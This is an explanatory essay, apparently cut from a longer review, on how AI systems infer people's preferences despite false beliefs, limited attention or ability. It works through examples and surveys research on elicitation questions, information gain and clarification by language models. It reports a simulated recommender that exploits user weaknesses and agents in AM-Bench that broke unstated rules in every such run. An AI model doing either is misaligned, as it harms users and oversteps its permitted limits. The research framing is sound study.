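The people choosing homes rated every attribute on a list, and their ratings were generally accurate both for the attributes they had used and for those they had ignored. So if the coffee teacher sees the laptop on such a list and answers that it played no part in how she moved the cup, the robot has better evidence that it didn't affect her movement than if she had never mentioned it. The robot still has to find out whether she would have liked to avoid the laptop.

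## What can be learned by asking people what they know and what they can do?

The robot could ask the coffee teacher whether she would have liked to keep the cup away from the laptop, and whether she was able to, given everything else she had to watch. Her answer about her ability can change what the robot can infer from her past behaviour about what she wants, even though it doesn't state what she wants.

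Maria's evenings with the plates fixed the difference between value and effort at −2. If the robot learns that lifting the plates costs her an effort of 4, the value must be 2, so she wants them up high. If the effort is only 2, the value is 0, so she doesn't care. Either way, the robot can reinterpret every evening on record without asking where she wants the plates. (Maria would say "my shoulder hurts" and not "four", so the robot also has to assume how much value a given amount of pain outweighs.)

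Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make the general point that an AI that knows a person's policy and planner can deduce the reward function. They exclude preferences that would not affect what the person does in any conceivable circumstances. A robot can deduce less, because it has seen the coffee teacher in only a few circumstances. Suppose her runs show that β times the weight for the laptop is 2, and she says enough about her attention for the robot to put β at one half. The weight must then be 4. But if she says that she never thought of the laptop, β was zero, and the robot learns only that her runs are not evidence that she doesn't care about it.

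### The commuter and the new road

Ignorance is the easiest limit to ask about. Suppose a woman has driven to work every day for a year by the old road, which is free and takes 45 minutes. A new road costs £3 and takes 25 minutes when clear, but 45 when jammed. It is clear nine mornings in ten, so it saves 18 minutes on average.

If she knows all this and cares only about time and money, she must value 18 minutes at less than £3, or an hour at less than £10. But if she thinks the new road is clear only one morning in five, she expects it to save four minutes on average, and her refusal to pay £3 shows only that she values an hour at less than £45. If she has never heard of the new road, her year of driving shows nothing about how much she values her time.

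Suppose an AI starts at even odds on whether she values an hour at £8 or £30. If it assumes that she knows the traffic, it will settle on £8, because at £30 an hour the new road would be worth £9 a day to her. The AI then asks her how likely the new road is to be clear tomorrow. If she says 90%, the assumption was right. If she says 20%, the new road would seem worth only £2 a day to her even at £30 an hour, so both values fit and the AI is back at even odds.

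Her answer would be more informative if she occasionally used the new road. Suppose she takes it on 27% of mornings and follows the noisily rational model, with β set to 1 and one point per pound. The new road must then seem £1 worse to her than the old one, so she values the time she expects to save at £2. That makes an hour worth £6.67 to her if she expects to save 18 minutes, or £30 if she expects to save four.

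### Manski's case for asking about beliefs

In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Manski (2004) argues that a person's choices usually fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers should ask people to state their expectations as probabilities.

One of his examples is the decision to go to college. Suppose a degree raises the earnings of able students a lot and of other students only a little. If students do not know this, they will all expect the average gain, and the able ones will be no more likely to enrol than the rest. A researcher who sees this pattern and assumes that students know how much they would gain may conclude that young people do not care about money.

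His other example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski imagines proposers with one of two aims, maximising their own winnings or maximising the product of both players' winnings, which is a strong form of fairness. Each also holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If there is £12 to divide, their best offers are:

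| Believed chance of acceptance | Offer by a selfish proposer | Offer by a fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at £0 to 100% at £6 | £3 | £6 |
| Rises from 0% at £0 to 100% at £6 | £6 | £6 |
| Rises from 0% at £0 to 100% at £12 | £6 | £8 |

Four of the six proposers offer £6, so an even split does not show that a proposer is fair. Asking what the proposer believes would show whether they are fair if the answer matched the top or bottom row of the table. If it matched the middle row, selfish and fair proposers would still make the same offer, so even an observer who knew their beliefs perfectly could not tell them apart.

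The usual way round the problem is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this hard to believe. Students trying to predict what a degree will earn them face the same difficulties as labour economists, who have better data and still disagree.

Asking requires a weaker assumption, that people report their beliefs faithfully, even if those beliefs are wrong. In a survey that Manski helped to run, men put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16% on average, while about 5% of men reported a burglary a year later. Suppose a man with the average belief pays £80 for a lock that would keep all burglars out for a year. An observer who assumed that he knew the true risk would infer that he would pay at least £1,600 to undo a burglary. Using his own estimate of the risk, the observer would infer at least £500. Asking him improves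 the inference even though his estimate is wrong, because he relied on that estimate when he bought the lock.

Answers of 50% need more care, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. According to an article on VoxEU, Barack Obama used the phrase in 2011 after intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at between 30% and 95%. Manski suggests letting people give a range. If the commuter says that the chance of a clear road is "somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent", the AI can conclude only that she values an hour at less than £45. If she had just said 50% and the AI had taken that literally, it would have put the limit at £18.

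An AI that knows she underestimates the new road can also tell her about the traffic and see whether she switches. If she values her time at £30 an hour, she would gain £6 a day by switching, but if she values it at £8, she would lose 60p. Manski warns, though, that little is known about how people revise their expectations. If she is sceptical and raises her estimate only from 20% to 25%, she will stay on the old road even if she values her time at £30 an hour. So the AI should ask for her estimate again before it decides that she doesn't mind the longer drive.

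### What choices can reveal over time

Most decisions also affect what a person can do later, so beliefs about the future matter more than in the commuter's case. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and AI researchers infer preferences from such sequences of choices. Both groups commonly use a version of the noisily rational model in which a person weighs the long-run value of each action, written Q:

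Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward of action a in situation s, and p is how likely the person thinks each next situation s′ is. V(s′) is the value of being in that situation, and γ is the weight given to the future. Choices reveal only differences in Q:

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

A low Q can come from a low reward or a pessimistic belief about what the action will lead to. There are also far more unknowns than observations. With ten situations and two actions, behaviour supplies ten probabilities, one for each situation, while the reward function contains 20 numbers and the beliefs another 180.

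Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that make the problem solvable. If the observer knows γ, the person's beliefs, and the reward of one action in every situation, it can infer all the other rewards. Researchers usually get the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, but they could ask people what they believe. An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer the beliefs. A tennis player who wants to win the game has a known reward, so Anderson and colleagues could use professional players' serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. Observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can also reveal the rewards, up to a constant, if the person understands how each environment works.

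The assumption about the known reward is easy to overlook. The commuter calculation assumed that the two roads differ for her only in time and toll. If the new road runs through a tunnel and she is afraid of tunnels, she may avoid it even though she knows it is usually clear and values an hour at £30. An AI that asked only about traffic would conclude that she does not mind a long drive. Rawat and Rust stress that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so an observer cannot detect the mistake from the data. They note that an observer can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanation in which Maria wants exactly what she does.

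AI researchers sometimes assume rational expectations without saying so. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which learn from recorded situations and actions without modelling anyone's beliefs, implicitly assume that people's expectations are correct. A system for Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning to learn drivers' preferences from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Any such system that assumes drivers know all the roads will treat a road they have never heard of as one they dislike.

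### Separating goals from beliefs in comparisons

Beliefs also affect people's answers when a robot shows them two recorded runs and asks which is better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose the grid is a row of seven squares with the treasure at the right-hand end, and the robot starts on the second square from the left. In run A it moves one square left, and in run B it moves two squares right. The robot loses a point for each step.

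A person who wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly will normally prefer run B, which leaves three steps to go, for a total of five, over run A, which leaves six, for a total of seven. But if she believes that a robot leaving the row on the left reappears on the right, she will think A leaves only one more step, for a total of two, and will choose A even though her goal is the same.

A robot that assumes she knows the layout will take her choice of A to mean that she likes the left-hand square. Marklund and Van Roy instead give each run a score with a separate place for her beliefs:

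score = rewards during the run + V(final situation)

V is her own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. There is a proof that if a reward function and a V together account for all her comparisons, the reward function expresses her real goals. The proof assumes that her goals fit some reward function, that she judges each run by the future she imagines following it, and that she imagines the run's effects eventually fading.

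They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step runs to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards.

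It learned faster when both runs in a pair ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. An AI could apply this by asking the commuter to choose between two completed journeys, one that took 25 minutes and cost £3 and one that took 45 minutes and was free. Her beliefs about traffic would not affect her answer, so choosing the paid journey would show that she values an hour at £9 or more.

These methods handle false beliefs better than other kinds of incapacity. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on whether people choose badly because their beliefs are wrong or because they cannot work out the best choice.

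### Asking people how sure they are

A person can have all the relevant facts and still not know which option is best for her. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) measures this uncertainty by asking people after a decision how sure they are that it was the right one for them.

In one experiment, 500 people saw lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability and nothing otherwise. They named the sure amount that they valued as highly as the lottery. They then stated, from 0% to 100%, how certain they were that the lottery's real value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. If someone answers 70%, her *cognitive uncertainty* is 30%. Other experiments used similar questions about estimating probabilities and forecasting the stock market. More than 3,000 people took part altogether.

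People reported some cognitive uncertainty in more than 80% of the lottery decisions and more than 90% of the probability estimates. Each person's level of uncertainty was fairly stable, and people who reported more uncertainty were more likely to answer differently when they faced the same problem again.

Enke and Graeber's model explains why this matters for inferring preferences. An unsure person's answer falls, on average, between the best answer for her and a middling answer that she would give without thinking:

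average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default answer

The harder it is for her to work out the best answer, the smaller λ is. Suppose she cares only about her average winnings, her default is $10 and λ is 0.6. A 10% chance of $20 is worth $2 to her, but on average she will say $5.20. A 90% chance is worth $18, but she will say $14.80. An observer who took her answers at face value would conclude that she loves long shots and dislikes small risks. An AI acting on that conclusion would buy her lottery tickets at more than twice what they are worth to her.

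Economists know this pattern well and often treat it as a bias of its own or even as a preference. Enke and Graeber found that it was stronger when people reported more cognitive uncertainty, and that it essentially disappeared in the typical decision where people reported none. When they made some problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as sums to be worked out, both the uncertainty and the distortion increased. A real taste for long shots should not depend on whether the screen shows "10%" or a sum that comes to 10%, so this is good evidence that much of the pattern is error. They make a similar case about time in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, arguing that people who seem very impatient may partly be unsure what is best for them.

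An AI could therefore ask how sure a person is and give her choice less weight if she is unsure. In the noisily rational model, this means using a lower β. Suppose the AI knows that one of two options is worth a point more to her than the other, but not which. If she is sure of her choice and β is 3, the option she chooses is 20 times as likely to be the better one as the worse one. If she is unsure and β is 0.5, it is only 1.6 times as likely.

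The AI still needs an assumption to turn her answer into a β, because an uncertainty of 30% does not mean that she moved 30% of the way towards her default. Enke and Graeber also caution that their measure does not show where the uncertainty comes from. She may have struggled with the arithmetic, or she may not know what she likes, and there is a settled preference for the AI to recover only in the first case. Someone who is confidently wrong will report no uncertainty, and the AI will mistake her error for a preference.

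### Mistakes and excuses about ability

People can also be wrong about their own abilities. Such mistakes matter less for things a person never attempts, because her belief about what she can do keeps her from trying. If the woman with arthritis leaves the pickle jar alone because she is sure she cannot open it, her belief explains her behaviour even if treatment has restored her grip.

When a person does attempt something, her actual ability affects the result, and a wrong answer about that ability leads to a wrong inference about what she wants. Suppose lifting the plates takes Maria an effort of 4, but she is proud and describes it as a 2. The robot will calculate that she places a value of 0 on having them up high and leave them on the low shelf. If she instead described it as a 6, the robot would double its estimate of how much she wants them up high.

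People also say they can't do something when they don't want to. Suppose Maria would mention her shoulder 80% of the time if it were the reason she used the low shelf. If she just didn't care where the plates went, she might still blame her shoulder 20% of the time when the robot asks casually. Blaming her shoulder would then favour that explanation by 4 to 1. But if her daughter asks reproachfully why the plates are never put away properly, Maria might blame her shoulder 60% of the time even if she doesn't care, and the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1. The robot will learn more if it asks in a way that doesn't make her feel she needs an excuse.

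The robot can check physical abilities by asking for a demonstration. It can ask Maria to pass it a plate at shoulder height, but it has no such test of whether she wants the plates up there. Attention is much harder to check. If the robot asks the coffee teacher to show that she can mind the cup and the laptop together, the request reminds her of the laptop, so the robot can't learn whether she would have minded both without a reminder.

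### The danger of learning weaknesses first

Gorman and Armstrong object to the whole approach of learning people's limits and then deducing their wants. An AI that knows someone's weaknesses can exploit them without giving anything in return, possibly long before it has worked out what the person values.

They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five relate to weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. If D is how far the video is from the user's preferences and W is how far it is from their weaknesses, then:

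P(user watches to the end) = exp(−D² − W²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100 × D²

The benefit is relative to doing something else, so a negative number means the user would have been better off not watching. Suppose one video has a D² of 0.05 and a W² of 0.5. The user will finish it 58% of the time and gain 5 points. Another video has a D² of 0.2 and a W² of 0.1. The user will finish it 74% of the time but lose 10 points. A service that recommends the video users are most likely to finish will recommend the second one.

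Across 150 simulated users, a service with this aim that had information about both preferences and weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of −2.4. When a service always chose the video the user would like best, users finished 46%, but the average benefit was about +3. A service that started with information about weaknesses only did the most harm at first, then less as it learned preferences. Initial harm was lowest when the service started with preferences only, and it grew as the service learned weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should directly learn what people value, instead of learning their biases and working backwards to their values.

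Their numbers depend on the service having a different aim from its users. The harmless service knew just as much about its users, but used that knowledge to choose what they would enjoy. If a robot is really working for Maria, knowing about her shoulder helps it serve her. But a service with a different aim can exploit people's ignorance, just as it can exploit a taste for cliffhangers. A navigation app that took a share of the tolls, for example, could profit by not correcting a driver who wrongly thought the free road was always jammed.

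Gorman and Armstrong reply that developers refine an AI's aims by trial and error, so the AI may already know people's weaknesses while its aims are still wrong. This is a good reason to limit what the AI asks. If the robot asks about Maria's shoulder only when it has to decide where the plates go, it learns much less that could be used against her than if it lists her weaknesses in advance.

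## Which question is worth asking, and when?

A robot that asks only when it has a decision to make must still choose what to ask. Suppose the robot can now lift Maria's plates into the high cupboard, but estimates only a 50% chance that she wants them there. It could ask her about the cupboard, her shoulder or the colour of her mugs. Every question interrupts her, and some answers would not help it decide. Researchers score questions in two main ways, which can favour different questions.

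### Information gain and the value of asking

*Information gain* is the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. For a question about the reward function θ,

information gain = H(θ) − expected H(θ | answer)

If Maria always answered correctly, asking whether she wants the plates up high would gain one bit.

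The *value of asking* is the expected improvement in the robot's decision, before subtracting the cost of the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it using V(b), the expected benefit of the best action for an AI with beliefs b:

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × V(beliefs after that answer) − V(beliefs now)

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that Maria wants the plates moved. If the robot moves them, she gains 2 points if she wanted that and nothing if she didn't. Either way, moving them loses 0.5 points for the time and the risk of breakages. Moving them without asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 points on average, while leaving them is worth 0. With a perfect answer, the robot would move them only when she wanted it, which is worth 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75. Asking therefore adds 0.25 points, and is worthwhile if the interruption loses less than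 that.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose Maria says yes 90% of the time when she wants the plates moved and 20% of the time when she doesn't. She then says yes 55% of the time. A yes raises the probability that she wants them moved to 82%, which gives moving them an expected value of 1.136. A no lowers the probability to 11%, and the robot leaves them where they are. Before subtracting the harm of the interruption, the expected value of asking is 0.55 × 1.136 = 0.625, so the most harm the interruption can do while asking remains worthwhile falls to 0.125. The information gain is 0.40 bits.

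Now suppose the robot loses only 0.2 points by moving the plates. The information gain is still 0.40 bits, because Maria's answers are as reliable as before. But even after a no, an 11% chance of gaining 2 points is worth 0.22 points, so the robot will move the plates whatever she says, and asking her is worth nothing.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example in which a planner must find the most profitable blend of sweets but has out-of-date ingredient prices. With the right prices, the best profit is $2,800. If only the price of glucose syrup is wrong, the planner expects $3,250 but chooses the same blend. Asking about that price would correct the forecast without changing the blend. A wrong price for maltose leads to a different blend, so that price is worth asking about.

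Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. If every benefit and penalty in Maria's kitchen were ten times as large, the value of asking would rise from 0.125 to 1.25, but the information gain would not change. Dong and colleagues make this objection to AI systems that keep asking until they reach a fixed level of confidence. They compared guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With the same penalty per question, their method led to several more rounds of questions about the disease than a method with a fixed confidence threshold.

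### When to stop

One practical advantage of information gain is that it gives a simple rule for when to stop asking. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) subtract each question's cost from its information gain, and prove that a robot trying to maximise the total should stop when even the best question scores below zero. The robot doesn't need to plan several questions ahead, because on average a question gains no more information after other answers than it would now. However, the cost has to be in bits, so someone must decide how many bits an interruption is worth, and a sensible figure would depend on the stakes.

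Several questions can be worth asking together even when no single one is worth asking alone. Suppose an AI earns 1 point for correctly guessing which of 100 equally likely animals a person is thinking of, and loses 0.05 points for each yes-or-no question it asks. One question raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1% to at most 2%, which adds 0.01 points on average, so an AI that looks only one question ahead would guess immediately. But seven questions are enough to identify the animal, which would leave the AI with 0.65 points.

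Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead and relies on a language model to estimate the probabilities, but it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when each question took 0.05 off the score. When each question took off 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. The language models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, which may have made further questions look more useful than they were.

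### Which questions separate the two explanations?

Maria uses the high cupboard on 12% of evenings. Either she doesn't care where the plates go (value 0, effort 2), or she wants them up high and has a bad shoulder (value 2, effort 4). The robot could ask, "Would you rather lift them up there or use the low shelf?" To answer, she would weigh the value against the effort, as she does every evening. The noisily rational model predicts that she will choose the cupboard 12% of the time under either explanation, so her answer can't help the robot tell them apart. Any question that leaves the obstacle in place has this problem, because it asks about the same choice the robot has already observed.

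The table compares this question with some others. The percentages in the first three rows come from the noisily rational model, and those in the last three are assumptions. The last column again assumes a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.5 for moving the plates.

| Query | Yes, or high cupboard, if she wants it but is unable | The same, if she does not care | Information gain (bits) | Value of asking |
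|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you rather lift them up there or use the low shelf?" | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Another demonstration, with nothing changed | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| "If I do the lifting, which do you choose, high or low?" | 88% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| "Do you want the plates up high?" | 51% | 16% | 0.10 | 0 |
| "If it took you no effort, would you want them up high?" | 90% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.125 |
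| "I think you'd like them up high but your shoulder stops you. Is that right?" | 95% | 40% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Asking for another demonstration fails for the same reason as the first comparison, unless the task changes. If a stool removed all the effort, another demonstration would be as useful as the option in the third row.

The third query compares two outcomes with the obstacle removed. It works, but not very well, because someone who doesn't care has to pick one and will pick the high cupboard half the time. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal" instead. With their formula and settings, Maria would give this answer 46% of the time if she doesn't care and 22% of the time if she wants the plates up high. Adding this option raises the information gain to 0.17 bits, but it doesn't raise the value of asking, because the robot would still move the plates after hearing "about equal".

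Comparisons suit the coffee robot better, because it can show the teacher two recorded runs that differ in how close the cup passes to the laptop. But if the runs also differ in the tilt of the cup, she may watch the tilt and overlook the laptop again. Bıyık and colleagues tested a way of choosing questions that favours pairs of runs differing mainly in one feature, because they thought people might find these easier to interpret. Such pairs would also help here, because the teacher would have few other differences to notice.

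"Do you want the plates up high?" is about one feature and is the most natural question on the list, but Maria may think the robot is asking whether she wants to put them there herself. The table is calculated as if she takes it this way half the time and, when she does, says yes only 12% of the time, whatever she wants. After a no, there would still be a 37% chance that she wants the plates up high, so the robot would move them anyway and the question would not affect what it does.

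Adding "if it took you no effort" removes this ambiguity, but it also makes it easier to say yes without caring. If a Maria who doesn't care said yes 40% of the time instead of 20%, because an effortless improvement sounds pleasant, the value of asking would fall from 0.125 to 0.075. An actual offer, such as "Shall I put them up for you?", also removes the obstacle, and it gives her more reason to think about her answer because the robot will act on it. A hypothetical also has to name the right obstacle. If Maria's obstacle is inattention rather than her shoulder, asking about effort may only puzzle her.

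### Stating a guess for the person to correct

The last query in the table states an explanation that Maria can correct. She might reply, "My shoulder's fine, I just never think of it," which denies the obstacle the robot had in mind but not the wish. Few yes-or-no questions would bring that out. But people may agree out of politeness, so the table includes a 40% chance that she says yes even if she doesn't care.

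Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested written guesses about people's preferences with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, some saw three guesses about what they liked, such as humour or emotional depth in films. One group could keep or remove each guess. Another could change each guess on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The midpoint was "indifferent", so this group could say directly that they did not care about something.

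The researchers then measured how well the choices and corrections together predicted other choices by the same person:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These gains are relative to a model that used the same features but learned only from the choices. The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. For the dilemmas, predictions were also best when the model gave the corrections little weight, less than it had during the experiment.

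In the film study, people who could keep or remove guesses about their tastes clearly preferred the resulting summary, though it predicted their choices no better. They may have preferred it because it flattered them, or because it reflected their values more accurately than their choices did.

### Questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues describe a question that seems good in theory but is nearly useless. A household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. It asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second because her answer would rule out half the range, but she cannot tell the two speeds apart.

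Suppose her favourite speed is either 3 or 7 metres per second, and she loses a point for each metre per second away from it. If she is asked to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 and her favourite is 3, she will choose 4.9 only 55% of the time, so her answer gives less than 0.01 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 also separates favourites below 5 from those above it, but if her favourite is 3, she will choose 2 in 98% of cases, so her answer gives 0.87 bits.

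Information gain favours the second question because it can also be written as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer | θ)

The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. An earlier method, called volume removal, chose questions by how many candidate reward functions they were expected to rule out, without considering how confidently the person could answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the ideal question under this method shows the person two identical runs. The method had worked in practice only because its search usually settled on some other question.

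Fifteen people answered questions from both methods in two simulations, and 12 did so with a real robot. In both the simulations and the robot test, they found the questions chosen by information gain easier. The researchers also compared the learned behaviour in the simulations, and people preferred what was learned from those questions. But the method depends on an accurate model of the person. A robot that thinks the coffee teacher is watching the laptop will expect her to answer a question about it easily, even if she never looked at it.

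The person must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies AI agents that fix software and concludes that a good question must be relevant to the task and answerable by a typical user. Someone who reports a fault can describe what went wrong on the screen, but may not know which part of the program caused it.

### Changing how people answer

The robot can also try to make people's answers fit its assumptions better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, did this with a driving game. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short stretches of driving. A learner might assume that they judge a stretch by the points collected in it, or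 by how good its decisions were. A detour to collect coins can score well on points but involve bad decisions.

When the screen showed the number of points collected, or how far the decisions fell short of the best possible, people's answers moved towards that standard. Training people to calculate one of these numbers had the same effect. Changing only the question had less effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Only nine people answered each version. In another game, which involved chance, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly moved answers towards a different one.

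Wording also matters for the coffee teacher. If the robot asks which run was done better, she may make allowances for how hard it is to watch the cup and the laptop at the same time. She has less reason to make those allowances if it asks which run she would rather have happen on her desk.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments cannot show whether training leaves preferences unchanged, because the researchers told participants what every coin and move was worth. Someone trained to judge a robot in her own kitchen by one number might come to care more about that number.

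Training may also tire people out. When people learned to judge decisions in one game and then answered questions about another, the training no longer had a significant effect on their answers. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to count points, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

### Leading questions and invented answers

A leading question makes one answer easier to give, and its effect on the robot's decision depends on which answer that is. Suppose the robot says, "You'd like these up high, wouldn't you?" and Maria agrees 98% of the time if she wants them there and 50% of the time if she doesn't. The information gain is 0.26 bits and the value of asking is 0.11, nearly as high as for the neutral question.

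If the robot says, "You're happy with them down there, aren't you?", Maria might object only 60% of the time if she wants the plates up high and 5% of the time if she doesn't. This question gains slightly more information, 0.28 bits, but is worth nothing because the robot should move the plates whatever she answers. Even if she agrees, there is a 30% chance that she wants them moved, which is enough to justify moving them. A robot that didn't account for how its wording affects her answer would take her agreement at face value and leave the plates where they are. On average it would get 0.44, less than the 0.5 it could get without asking.

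The two questions differ because one of the robot's mistakes is worse than the other. Moving plates that Maria doesn't care about loses 0.5, but leaving them when she wants them moved loses 1.5. If moving them needlessly were the worse mistake, the question that invites a yes would be the harmful one instead.

Maria may also answer without having thought about it. In the choice blindness experiments described earlier, people fluently explained choices they had never made, so a ready answer doesn't show that she had a view before the robot asked. Suppose she says whatever comes to mind 30% of the time, with yes and no equally likely, and otherwise says yes at the earlier rates of 90% and 20%. The value of the neutral question then falls from 0.125 to about 0.01. Asking again may not help, because she may remember her first answer and repeat it. It would be better to let her say "I don't know"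 or to ask when she is reaching for the cupboard.

### Language models as questioners

In much of the earlier research, robots chose from questions with a fixed form, such as comparisons of two runs. Large language models can write their own questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models interview people about their preferences with free-form questions. They reported initial evidence that this was sometimes more accurate and less effort than approaches such as having people write a prompt.

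Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when they needed to either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depends on whether the request is ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the person's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches it what to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. That score doesn't measure whether its questions would have changed what it did.

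Other tests remove something from a model's instructions and measure what the model does. The missing item is usually a fact or rule that a person could simply state, so these tests are easier than finding out whether Maria is unable or doesn't care.

One such test measured the effect of timing. An answer is worth less once the AI has acted on a wrong guess, just as there is less point in asking Maria about the cupboard when half the plates are already on the shelf. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 incomplete tasks from the collection described in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and supplied the missing information at different points in the work. On one set of tasks, models that were never told the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Telling them the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but telling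 them halfway through raised it only to 44%. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about the halfway point.

In the paper's results, models repairing software succeeded 68% of the time when they were given a missing rule 90% of the way through, compared with 56% when they never received it. This is an exception to the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

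In another 300 sessions, the models could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The two that did ask generally asked too late for questions about the goal.

Newer models still ask too rarely about what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks. With complete instructions, the models finished the task without breaking a rule in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, this fell to 12.5%. When the instructions left out the rules, the models finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a rule every time. The test is harsh because nobody had told the models the rules, but they could have asked. Instead, they acted as if anything not forbidden was allowed,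 much as a robot might assume that a person who doesn't mention a laptop doesn't care about it.

Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the models' questions would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. Nobody answered the questions in the experiment, so the estimates assume that a model that got answers would have done as well as one with complete instructions. How often models asked also depended on the software that connected them to their tools. With one program, they asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, and with the other three in 8.5% to 10.7%.

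Tang and colleagues tested most directly whether models ask about what matters. Their 43 planning tasks include scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. A program calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if the planner doesn't know a given fact. Many facts that matter have a twin that sounds just as important but never changes the best plan. For example, one vehicle's early return might change the best routes, while another's makes no difference. The models could ask a simulated person questions before submitting a plan. The loss in this table runs from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out:

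| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Average loss | Average loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The last column shows that these models can usually plan well when they have the facts. Before submitting their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. Even this small difference disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

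The simulated person answered only questions about specific things, so the models learned nothing by asking "Is there anything else I should know?" In a kitchen, the robot might learn a good deal by asking Maria that. But in other ways, real people were less helpful than simulated ones. When 19 people took the same role and saw a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary language model playing the person left it out only 7% of the time, so Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated person to answer more like the human participants.

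## Has asking been shown to separate neglect from indifference?

Merker and colleagues, who devised the coffee-cup example, developed a way for the robot to find out whether its teacher is indifferent to the laptop or has neglected it, meaning she cares about it but gave it too little attention. Their May 2026 study gives some evidence that naming a feature helps a robot learn from people who care about it. It doesn't show that a robot can identify people who don't care, because nobody in the study was indifferent to the features the robot asked about.

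### Finding what the teacher neglected

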